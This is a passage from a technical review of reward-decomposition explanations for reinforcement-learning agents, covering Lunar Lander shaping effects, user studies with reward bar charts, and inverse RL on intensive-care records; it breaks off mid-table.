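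The failure is easiest to see in cell (3,4), directly below a treasure chest. The agent should go up, but the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into the wall until the episode ended. Its bars showed similar treasure values for every action, but additional gold for the three actions that did not end the episode. The gold values were calculated as if the agent would walk off and collect gold, while the treasure values were calculated as if it would take the treasure. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a 15-point treasure by one move reduces its value by only 0.15 points, so even a small predicted reward for gold it never collected kept the agent in place.

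The bar for gold was inaccurate, since the agent never collected any. But the value it showed did drive the agent's choice, so the bar correctly identified the cause of the agent's behaviour.

This is strong evidence against using HRA for explanation, but weaker evidence that drQ works with neural networks in general, because the Cliffworld networks were linear and their input only marked which cell the agent was in. As van Seijen and colleagues point out for a similar design, such a network amounts to a table. The experiment therefore tested accuracy in roughly the case the theorem already covers. It also showed little sign of decomposed SARSA's bias towards the exploring policy, although the agents were still exploring 10% of the time.

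### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, a standard test environment, the agent fires a main engine or one of two side engines to bring a spacecraft down on a pad. It earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. Gymnasium's documentation, *Lunar Lander*, lists a fuel penalty of 0.3 points per frame for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the shaping rewards, which guide the agent on the way down, into four components for the craft's angle, its leg contact with the ground, its distance from the pad and its speed. The networks here had a hidden layer of 64 units, and there were no exact values to compare with the bars.

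The agents trained with drQ and decomposed SARSA landed consistently. The HRA agent got worse with training and ended up crashing, either by rising out of the frame or by toppling over. The RDX before one crash showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

More surprisingly, shaping components governed almost all the successful agents' decisions. Near the pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of speed and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues took this as a warning to designers, who ultimately want the agent to optimise the real objective.

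This seems impossible at first. The lorry example showed that correctly discounted potential-based shaping has no effect on an RDX, so all four components should cancel.

The reason they don't is in the environment's code, *lunar_lander.py*. There, the potential Φ is −100 times the distance from the pad, −100 times the speed and −100 times the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground. The code differs from correct shaping in two ways. First, each step's shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ on the new potential, which adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. Second, when an episode ends, the code replaces the entire reward for the last step with +100 or −100, so it never subtracts the potential the agent has built up.

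Suppose the last state before that final step is sₙ. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards from the current state s₀ gives

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{\,n-1}\Phi(s_n)$$

The weights on the future potentials add up to 1, so the total value of the shaping components is a weighted average of those potentials minus the current one. The current potential is the same for every action and cancels when actions are compared, but the average depends on where the action leads. With γ at 0.99 and 50 frames a second, most of the weight falls on the next two seconds of flight. In effect, the shaping rewards the agent for being near the pad, slow and upright during that time. An action that lowers the average speed by 0.05 in the code's units gains 5 points, far more than the 0.3-point penalty for a frame of main-engine fuel.

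Juozapaitis and colleagues say they modified the simulator slightly to separate the components, so this explanation applies to their agents if they kept the standard formula. In that case, their chart represented the reward correctly, and shaping dominates because of how this environment implements it. A designer could correct both departures and retrain the agent. The shaping bars should then disappear from every RDX, and any that remained would measure the error in the agent's estimates.

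The crash bar for a particular decision can also be very short even if the agent learned most of its flying from the crash penalty. The RDX compares one frame of thrust with one frame without it, after which the agent follows the same policy in both cases. If the agent can land safely either way, the crash component is nearly equal for both actions, and the difference between them is close to zero.

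The decomposition also exposed a fault in training. HRA's estimates included huge positive values for components that, according to Juozapaitis and colleagues, could only subtract points, such as the speed penalty. They traced these values to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network. Its adaptive step sizes could push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. Later updates used that estimate in their targets, and the error grew. A single total would have hidden the problem by combining positive and negative components.

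The speed penalty is a poor example, though, if the standard formula applied. Braking raises the potential, so the speed component rewards the agent for slowing down. A fast lander that will soon be slow should have a positive value for that component, up to 100 times its present speed. Crashes and fuel use never earn points, so positive values for those components are clear errors.

### How strongly each component steers the agent

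*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actor-critic agents, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. These agents can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to open a throttle, so there may be no obvious second action to compare. The researchers therefore measured each component's influence by removing its Q-value from the total and seeing how much this changed the direction in which training would adjust the action. This amounts to measuring how steeply the component's Q-value changes as the action changes. A component that contributes 50 points whatever the agent does therefore has no influence, even though its bar is large.

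Over ten training runs in Lunar Lander, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence. This agrees with the 2019 finding, although the algorithm was different and the controls were continuous. The values for the crash penalty also drifted above zero. When the researchers forced them to stay negative, the bar charts became easier to read, but the agent didn't land any better. Evidently a bar can be wrong without hurting performance, so good performance isn't evidence that the bars are right.

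MacGlashan and colleagues also used the components to find and fix faults. After touchdown, the agent's forecast of the landing bonus stayed flat although the bonus was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and nothing in the agent's observations changes during the wait. Adding a clock that starts when the craft stops moving improved the forecast. In another environment, a two-legged robot learned to stand still because the penalty for falling had more influence early in training than the reward for walking. The robot made more progress early on when the researchers lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Both fixes tested a diagnosis by changing its supposed cause, which provides stronger evidence than a chart alone.

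Learning many values is harder than learning one. A simple version of their algorithm performed clearly worse than the same algorithm without decomposition, and they needed two changes to the training procedure to close the gap. They also warn that the components describe only the agent's current policy. If a designer doubles the weight on fuel, doubling the fuel bar does not predict what the agent will do after retraining, because its policy will change too.

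### Splitting the value by time

A component's bar adds up rewards that may arrive at very different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by future time step instead, a method they call temporal reward decomposition. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look much alike. Split by step, they are:

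| | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

To learn these figures, the network has one output for each of the next N steps and a final output for everything later. The target for the current step is the reward just received. For each later step, the target is the forecast made from the next state, shifted by one step and discounted. When Towers and colleagues trained the network on the sum alone, it did not recover the separate steps, because the same sum can be split in many ways. For long tasks, each output can cover several steps, though this makes the timing less precise. The researchers also retrained existing agents for three Atari games to use the method, and the new agents came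 close to the originals' scores.

This split does not require a designer to name the components, but it does not distinguish a coin from a treasure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides the value by both component and time step. For pulling out from behind the lorry, with γ at 0.9, the first and second moves contribute 2 and 5.4 for progress, −2 and −1.8 for fuel, and −1 and 0 for risk. This shows that all the risk comes in the first move and most of the progress in the second.

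When designers wrote the reward, the time at which each point arrives is a fact about the environment. When IRL learned the reward, the timing is unreliable because shaping can move points between steps, as it did for the driver behind the lorry. A chart split by time therefore lacks the protection against shaping that an RDX for whole Q-values has.

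## User studies in a strategy game, a driving simulator and Pacman

People can draw the wrong conclusion about an agent even from a correct chart, and few researchers check whether they do. Only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey of explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The main evidence on reward bars comes from early experiments, published between 2019 and 2023, that used simple games and participants with little or no AI training.

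### A game with four targets

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues brought 124 people into a lab at Oregon State University for sessions of up to two hours. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Commercial strategy games offer so many choices that two observers may attend to different ones, so the researchers wrote a much simpler game in which everyone judged the same decisions.

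On each turn, the agent sees a map divided into quadrants and has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damaging the target and 100 for destroying it. When the agent destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left.

The reward had six components. Enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities each had one component for damage and one for destruction. A separate neural network estimated the Q-values for each component, and the agent took the action whose Q-values had the largest sum. It learned by decomposed SARSA, which estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will keep exploring.

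Participants followed the agent through 14 decisions. Each time, they looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw reward bars for every action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game (such as an object's health, size or side) that most affect the networks' estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the attack and its effect on the score. At the end, everyone wrote down how the agent made its decisions.

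### Better descriptions, but no clear gain in prediction

Anderson and colleagues graded each description. Four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25% each, with small additions for subtler observations and small deductions for mistakes.

People who saw bars wrote better descriptions than people who didn't (p = .0123, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 80 experiments). This comparison pools the four groups into two halves, each including one group that saw saliency maps, so the effect of the maps roughly cancels. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = .0858). When each group was compared with the control group, only the people who saw both bars and maps did significantly better (p = .005). Each group had only about 30 members, so the study could have missed a real benefit from bars alone. The experiment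 supports using bars as part of an explanation, but it does not show that people given only bars understand an agent better than people who just watch it.

Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its long-term score, 36 had seen bars. This split is unlikely to be due to chance, but the instructions may partly explain it, because the researchers had told participants who saw bars that these were the AI's prediction of its future score. The evidence for the remaining differences is weaker. Nine of the 13 people who noticed that the agent looked ahead had seen bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps. If the explanations made no difference, each split would still be at least this uneven more than one time in eight.

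Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, and which group did best varied from one decision to the next.

At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. All four groups did no better than random guessing, and everyone in the bars-only group got decision 10 wrong. One person in that group expected the agent to attack the big fort with the least health. Some people who had seen both bars and maps answered correctly and commented that the agent would protect its own health. This suggests a limit of the bars, which show what each attack is worth on the current map but not how that worth depends on the agent's health. A viewer therefore can't work out new values when the map changes.

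The bars seem to have helped more at decision 4, where the agent attacked an enemy fort and left an enemy tank free to threaten a friend. Only 23% of participants predicted this correctly, but about two-thirds of those who did had seen bars. One participant wrote that a fort was worth more points than a tank, which is the kind of fact a bar chart shows directly.

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. At decision 6, one participant in the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant who had seen both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the targets' allegiance and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group were right, so explanations could improve accuracy only a little.

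Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations would cancel out the effects they wanted to study. That is reasonable, but with 14 decisions and four groups, some reversals will happen by chance, so the accounts of single decisions are better read as hypotheses about when bars help than as findings.

The evidence on workload is more consistent. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added combined. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. An auditor without a deadline might cope better, but the experiment didn't test that.

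### An unfounded fear of harming allies

Eight participants, all of whom had seen bars, noticed something odd in the agent's values. The bars for harm to friends were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other target. One participant wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" if it met a map full of friendly forts.

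Anderson and colleagues traced these values to SARSA's assumption that exploration continues. During training the agent attacked at random, 90% of the time at first and 10% by the end, and some of those attacks hit friends. The trained agent's forecasts still included the penalties for such accidents.

Suppose that one of the four quadrants always holds a friend, that hitting it costs 100 points, and that the agent explores 10% of the time. It then has a 2.5% chance of hitting the friend on each future turn, an average cost of 2.5 points. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, the cost over a long life comes to

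$$2.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 22.5$$

The bar for harm to friends would therefore be −22.5 for an attack on an enemy, although the trained agent will never incur any of that penalty. If two attacks leave the agent equally likely to survive, the error is the same for both and cancels out in the reward difference explanation (RDX). But if one attack is likely to get the agent killed, that attack avoids the imaginary future penalties and gains up to 22.5 points over the other. The participant who wrote the study's highest-scoring description gave a similar explanation, writing that the agent had come to put a positive value on its own destruction because it gave so much weight to possible harm to its allies.

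These bars showed all six values whose sum determined the agent's choice, but they were inaccurate because they predicted penalties that the agent would not incur. Anderson and colleagues call their explanations "sound" because they neither approximated nor simplified them. The term describes how they displayed the networks' outputs, which could still be poor forecasts. Their instructions to participants had the same ambiguity, since the bars did show the agent's prediction of its score, but that prediction was wrong.

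Like the phantom gold in Cliffworld, these penalties were imaginary but drove the agent's choices. An accurate chart would have shown almost no harm to friends, and it would not have explained why the agent took the risks it did. Comparing the penalty that drives the choice with the penalty the agent later receives reveals the fault. Participants could roughly make this comparison because they saw the bars and also watched the agent spare its friends.

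Roughly half the participants saw bars, so about one in eight of those who could have spotted the fault mentioned it. That may understate what people can find, because the final question asked them to describe how the agent worked, not to look for errors. But participants could not have identified SARSA as the cause from the bars alone, and the researchers needed their knowledge of the training method to find it.

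### Ranking what an agent cares about

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues gave people a narrower task: to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. They recruited 164 people online for a driving simulator and another 164 for Pacman. After they removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained in the driving study and 159 in the Pacman study.

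In the driving simulator, four cars had different rewards for the same kinds of behaviour:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every car also lost 3 points for crashing, which ended the drive. In Pacman, three agents mainly pursued normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts, which Pacman can eat for a short time after swallowing a power pill.

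The study varied whether participants saw reward bars and how the moments they saw were selected. Some participants saw moments that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS picked because the choice of action mattered a great deal, and others saw moments drawn at random from the agent's play. Participants without bars watched short videos, while those with bars saw still images beside the charts. Because the participants with bars did not see the agent move, the study does not measure the effect of adding bars to a video.

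Bars improved accuracy in both environments. In the driving simulator, each group with bars did better than each group without (p between .014 and .018). In Pacman, the same four comparisons all gave p < .001. Among people without bars, those shown moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS did better than those shown random moments in Pacman (p = .002), but not in the driving simulator. Among people with bars, using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the moments made no significant difference overall.

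It may have helped when two of the agent's priorities were close. The researchers report these success rates for two difficult agents:

| Agent | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments with bars | HIGHLIGHTS with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman, blue ghosts | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Bars made more difference than the choice of moments for the fast driver, but less for the ghost hunter, where even the best group did no better than guessing. The samples are small, so the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% rate is 41% to 69%. Results across agents were better. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who saw bars scored 60% of the maximum, compared with 37% for people who saw saliency maps in a similar earlier study.

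The people who saw bars were not correspondingly more confident. In the driving simulator, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between groups. In Pacman, satisfaction was lowest among those who watched random moments without bars (4.93 out of 7). The other three groups averaged between 5.34 and 5.39, although those with bars were right more often than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars.

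Septon, Huber and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. Each question named two rewards and the chart showed a bar for each, so participants could answer by checking which bar was usually taller. The fit was even closer in Pacman, because the researchers had decided what each agent preferred by watching its actions and its Q-values, which are what the bars display. The study is good evidence that untrained people can read reward bars and sum up what they see over five or eight moments. It does not test whether they can predict an agent's next action or find a fault in the agent.

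The word "priority" is also ambiguous. An agent may value a ghost at 20 points and a pill at 1 and still spend its time on pills because the maze is full of them. In the driving simulator, the researchers describe priorities by the size of the rewards in the table, where the fast driver gets 5 points for changing lanes and 8 for speeding up. If it expected to change lanes twice as often as it sped up, its bar for changing lanes would be 2 × 5 = 10 for every 8 points of speeding up. A participant who read the chart correctly would then say that changing lanes was the higher priority, which contradicts the table.

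### In what sense HRA's bars are true

The driving and Pacman agents learned with the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which trains each component's network as if the agent will pursue only that component from then on. Septon, Huber and colleagues write that an agent's reward decomposition values "reflect its true decision-making policy". Both agents did use the values shown in the bars to choose actions, but those values were not accurate estimates of the reward the agents would go on to collect.

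In a simplified example, the Good Citizen starts in the right-hand lane, and each move either keeps the lane or changes it. The car earns 8 points whenever a move ends in the right-hand lane and 3 points whenever it changes lanes. The example ignores speed, traffic and the end of the drive, and uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Right-hand lane | Changing lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, HRA | 80 | 27 | 107 |
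| Change lanes, HRA | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Keep lane, correct | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Change lanes, correct | 72 | 5.7 | 77.7 |

The best policy is to stay in the right-hand lane permanently, and the HRA agent does so. Its chart also shows the right reason, which is that the right-hand lane's 8-point advantage outweighs the loss of lane-change points. But the chart's value for staying includes 27 points for lane changes, even though the car will never make one. A car would earn those 27 points by changing lanes on every later move.

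Both versions of the chart rank the right-hand lane first, so a participant would give the same answer with either. High scores on the ranking task are not evidence that the bars were accurate. A prediction task would reveal more, because a participant who believed the 27 points were accurate would expect the car to change lanes soon.

The driving charts also had no bar for the crash penalty, since the three components covered only the positive rewards. If the researchers included the penalty in the values of the other components, a bar for speeding up partly reflected the risk of a collision. If they left it out of all three, the agents' only reason to avoid a crash was that they would lose further rewards when the drive ended. Either way, participants couldn't see how much the car did to avoid an accident, which is probably what most people would want to know about a self-driving car.

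### Showing where the other action leads

A bar chart compares two actions but doesn't show what would happen after either. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) added this information with short videos of the same driving simulator. Each video shows what the car really did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its normal policy for a few more moves. The alternative car appears as an outline that moves away from the real one.

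The fuller account, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), reports two experiments on three cars. In one, 115 people each saw a single type of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw every type except the plain summary. Their success rates at identifying the cars' priorities were:

| Explanation | 115 people, one type each | 49 people, several types |
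|---|---|---|
| Summary of key moments | 31% | not tested |
| Contrasting videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and contrasting videos | 64% | 63% |

The combination beat either method alone in both experiments (p < .001), and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. In the smaller experiment, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. The larger experiment does not have this weakness and gave nearly the same result. The combination helped most with a car that valued both changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. Those two rewards are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one.

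In the strategy game, by contrast, the people with the most information had the most trouble. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Amitai and colleagues used three components, while Anderson and colleagues used six, and compared two actions at a time. Their participants could also return to the explanations while answering, whereas players of the strategy game had to predict each attack before seeing any explanation of it.

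People still found the combination tiring. Of the 49 who could compare the methods, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, with one calling it too confusing. A company that chose its audit display by user preference would probably have dropped the combination, even though it worked best. Confidence did not differ significantly between methods in either experiment.

The choice of moments also mattered. Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with random moments. When these were informative, all the explanations helped. When they weren't, people did worse than chance with either bars or videos alone, and better than chance only with both. Someone who wants an agent to look good could exploit this by choosing uninformative moments to explain.

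These cars also learned by HRA, so their bars could include rewards they would never collect. Viewers can partly check the bars against the videos. If a bar indicates many lane changes but the car then keeps to its lane, the viewer has a reason to doubt the bar. Amitai and colleagues did not test whether anyone doubted the bars for this reason.

### Do later studies agree?

The user studies from 2025 and 2026 considered here tested other kinds of explanation, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward bars. Like the earlier work, they found that people are poor judges of how well they understand an agent. Their results on prediction are more encouraging than those of the strategy-game study.

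In a 2025 experiment by Towers and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals a Pacman agent was pursuing. The agents had learned to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to stay alive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The experiment compared four kinds of explanation, including temporal reward decomposition, which shows when an agent expects its rewards but not what they are for. People who saw this explanation were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent trying to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. People who saw videos of what the agent had done in similar situations during training were right 53.0% of the time.

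The experiment doesn't show how bars divided by type of reward would have performed. Each agent had only one or two sources of reward, so a bar labelled "dots" would have given away the answer. The test would therefore have favoured such bars even more than the ranking task did. Towers and colleagues cite the Septon study as another case of poor performance combined with high confidence, but they describe its task as choosing the better of two agents. Participants actually ranked rewards, and bars clearly improved their answers.

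For most of the explanations that Towers and colleagues tested, participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. When people saw rewards split by time, "very confident" answers were right 35.5% of the time and "unconfident" ones 30.6%. Confidence was somewhat more informative with the videos, where the figures were 60.3% and 31.2%. Participants rated the time-split explanation the hardest of the four to understand, yet their accuracy with it was the second highest. The researchers acknowledge that some people found the instructions confusing and that four questions per explanation gave them little data about each person.

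*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also uses strategy games, but it explains an agent's strategy with graphs of how the numbers of different units affect one another. Experts who inspected a strategy with these graphs found them useful, but this part of the evaluation was exploratory and qualitative. Because opinions were only weakly related to accuracy in the Pacman experiment, the experts' favourable opinion is modest evidence that they understood the agent better.

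*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reported a more favourable result on prediction than the strategy-game study. Participants saw a map of a search-and-rescue mission and an explanation of when agents would carry out a task, then answered questions about what the agents would do. Explanations that covered how the agents depended on one another worked better than explanations drawn from each agent separately. The two studies do not really conflict, because participants in the rescue study had an explanation of the behaviour they were predicting, while Anderson and colleagues asked theirs to apply what they had learned on one map to the next.

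Understanding an agent better does not always help an auditor decide what to do with it. *GANterfactual-RL* tested altered game images that show what would have made a Pacman agent act differently. People who saw these images scored about twice as high as a control group at identifying what mattered to each agent (1.65 versus 0.8 on average), but they were no better at choosing which agent should play on their behalf. Huber, Demmler and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. For instance, an aggressive agent that hunts ghosts can outscore the agent that survives longest, but many people assume that the longest survivor will score the most points.

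In an experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants had to accept or reject a new version of an agent. Some saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and others saw them on the board they had just been working with. When the new version was worse overall, 72.7% of the first group's choices were correct, compared with 42.0% of the second group's. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

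## Intensive care: inferring the goals behind clinicians' treatment decisions

Designers wrote the rewards that people saw as bars in the games and driving simulators, but nobody wrote a reward for the doctors and nurses of an intensive care unit. The hospital records what they measured and which treatments they gave, and an analyst has to use IRL to infer what they were trying to achieve.

IRL is hard to apply in medicine. Most of the IRL methods described so far train trial policies in a simulator or on a known map, but analysts may not test policies on critically ill patients and have no reliable simulator of them. They have only a fixed batch of records, so researchers call this setting batch IRL. The records mix the decisions of many clinicians, and nobody knows the policy behind them. Those decisions also depend on each patient's history. For example, a blood pressure of 70 suggests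 improvement if the reading an hour earlier was 50, but decline if it was 90.

Simple comparisons of patient records can also make a helpful drug look harmful, because doctors give aggressive treatments to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever they receive. To explain why a doctor chose a drug, the analyst first needs a fair estimate of what the drug would have done.

### Forecasting each treatment, then weighing the forecasts

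Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, treat a clinician's choice as a preference among forecasts. Their method, counterfactual IRL, first estimates what would happen to a patient under each treatment. It then learns how much weight each predicted outcome needs for the clinicians' choices to look best:

$$R(h_t,a_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{i,t+1}[a_t] \mid h_t\big]$$

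Here h is the patient's history of measurements and treatments, and Y[a] is what the next measurements would be under treatment a. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For a tumour patient, the outcomes might be tumour volume and side effects, both with negative weights. A doctor who puts the larger weight, in absolute value, on tumour volume treats more aggressively.

An ordinary forecasting model trained on the records would absorb the doctors' habit of treating sicker patients differently. Bica and colleagues therefore use an existing network that summarises each history in a way that does not reveal which treatment the patient received next. Its forecasts are reliable only under three assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the one the given treatment produces, every treatment must have had some chance of being chosen at every step, and the records must include everything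 that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this last assumption "no hidden confounders".

With the forecasts in place, the method follows a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which alternates between choosing weights and training a policy on them. Here, forecasts stand in for real patients. For each history and treatment, the total μ that a trial policy would collect is the next forecast outcome plus the discounted total from then on:

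$$\mu^\pi(h,a) = \phi(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu^\pi(h',a')\big]$$

Here φ is the forecast, and h′ is the history with the treatment and its forecast outcome added. The clinicians' totals, μ_E, come from the forecasts for the treatments they gave. Each round sets the new weights to μ_E minus the blend of the trial policies' totals that is closest to μ_E so far. If patients under the trial policies have more fever than the clinicians' patients, fever gets a negative weight. At the end, the method returns the weights whose policy produced the totals closest to μ_E.

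An analyst can draw reward bars from the weights and the totals μ(h,a) alone. These bars avoid the error in HRA's charts because they all assume the same future policy, that of the trained agent. Bica and colleagues say that they do not assume doctors forecast these totals or use a linear reward. The bars therefore show the quantities the agent uses to choose treatments, but they only describe the doctors' behaviour.

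### Known weights, then real patients

To test whether the method finds the right weights, Bica and colleagues simulated a doctor who gave tumour volume a weight of −0.3 and side effects a weight of −0.7. Both outcomes depended on the previous five steps. Over ten training runs with 10,000 simulated patients, counterfactual IRL recovered the weights more closely than two other versions of the method, and it matched 82% of the simulated doctor's decisions. The version with an ordinary forecasting model got the order of the weights right, but its weights varied much more between runs, and it matched 78% of the decisions. The version that ignored the patient's history failed to recover the weights and matched 63%.

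This is good evidence that the estimation works when its assumptions hold. The simulated doctor cared about exactly the two outcomes on the list, her reward was linear, the records left nothing out, and the researchers knew her discount factor. We don't know whether any of these conditions hold for real doctors.

The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. In the records of 6,631 patients who had received antibiotics, the method gave the largest weight to reducing temperature and the next largest to white blood cell count, which rises during infections. It matched 83.4% of the recorded decisions, while the other methods matched between 70.1% and 77.5%. Bica and colleagues plotted the weights' relative sizes and noted that the top two agree with medical guidelines. They thank one person for help interpreting the medical results but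 report no formal review by clinicians.

Lower temperature may still not be what the doctors wanted. If they prescribe antibiotics to clear infections, temperature gets a large weight because it falls as the infection clears. Bica and colleagues' commentary supports this reading, because it explains the prescriptions by the danger of leaving a serious infection untreated. A reward for lower temperature predicts those prescriptions well, but an agent that pursued it and could also give paracetamol might bring down the fever and leave the infection untreated.

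### Disputing one decision

Suppose a clinician gives an antibiotic to a patient with a fever. An analyst has scored fever and kidney strain from 0 (none) to 1 (severe) and learned reward weights of −0.6 for fever and −0.4 for kidney strain. For simplicity, only the next day counts.

| | Fever | Kidney strain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with antibiotic | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Forecast if she waits | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
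| Reward with antibiotic | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Reward if she waits | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Difference | +0.24 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

According to the chart, she accepted some harm to the kidneys in order to bring down the fever. She could object in several ways.

The clinician might say that the forecast is wrong, because she chose a drug that spares the kidneys and expected a strain of 0.2 with or without it. In that case, she never made the trade-off, and any negative weight on fever explains her choice. An auditor can check the forecast for the antibiotic against what happened to the patient. The forecast for waiting is harder to check because this patient received the antibiotic.

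Or she might say that an outcome is missing. She was worried about septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, and put its risk at 0.1 with the antibiotic and 0.4 without. With weights of −0.2 for fever, −0.4 for kidney strain and −0.4 for shock, the antibiotic scores −0.30 and waiting scores −0.38. The choice is the same, but shock contributes 0.12 in favour of treatment and fever contributes 0.08. The original chart showed shock's contribution as fever's because shock was not on the list of outcomes.

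Finally, she might dispute the weights and say that she cares equally about fever and kidneys. Equal weights give −0.40 for the antibiotic and −0.45 for waiting, so her decision is consistent with that claim. If she said instead that kidneys matter twice as much as fever, her decision would be evidence against that claim, provided that the forecasts were right. But any fever weight above three-quarters of the kidney weight favours treatment, so settling a dispute about weights takes other decisions with different forecasts.

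### Curves instead of weights

A single weight makes every extra degree or unit of pressure equally good or bad. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, object that doctors usually want to keep a measurement within a range, such as a temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. They keep the forecasts but replace the weighted sum with a generalized additive model, which has one curve per outcome:

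$$R = f_1(Y_1) + f_2(Y_2) + \dots + f_k(Y_k)$$

If the reward for blood pressure has a fixed weight of 0.01 per unit, raising a patient's pressure from 55 to 65 adds the same reward as raising it from 105 to 115, although only the first change treats dangerously low pressure. A curve can instead show a threshold, a target range, or a stretch where further improvement adds no reward. The total is still a sum of components, and a reader can plot each one on its own graph.

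Chang and colleagues learned the curves by adversarial IRL, giving the classifier forecasts of the patient's next state as input. They first tested the method in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose true reward they had chosen. For blood glucose, the middle of five levels scored 0 and the extremes scored −0.8. Only the combination of curves and forecasts found the correct peak. Its policy earned −0.894, close to the expert's −0.883, while the linear version earned −6.449. This experiment did not test the forecasting step, because they gave the method the simulator's true dynamics.

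When they planted a linear reward instead and set the discount factor to 0.5, the linear method learned the wrong direction for glucose. Its policy still earned 0.343, compared with the expert's 0.345, so the error did not show in the agent's performance, as with the crash bars in Lunar Lander.

The same thing seems to have happened with real patients. Chang and colleagues studied 9,404 intensive care stays in which clinicians treated low blood pressure with fluids or vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The linear reward matched 74.8% of their actions and the curves matched 74.7%, yet the two rewards describe very different doctors:

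| Outcome | Curves | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Slightly better when higher |
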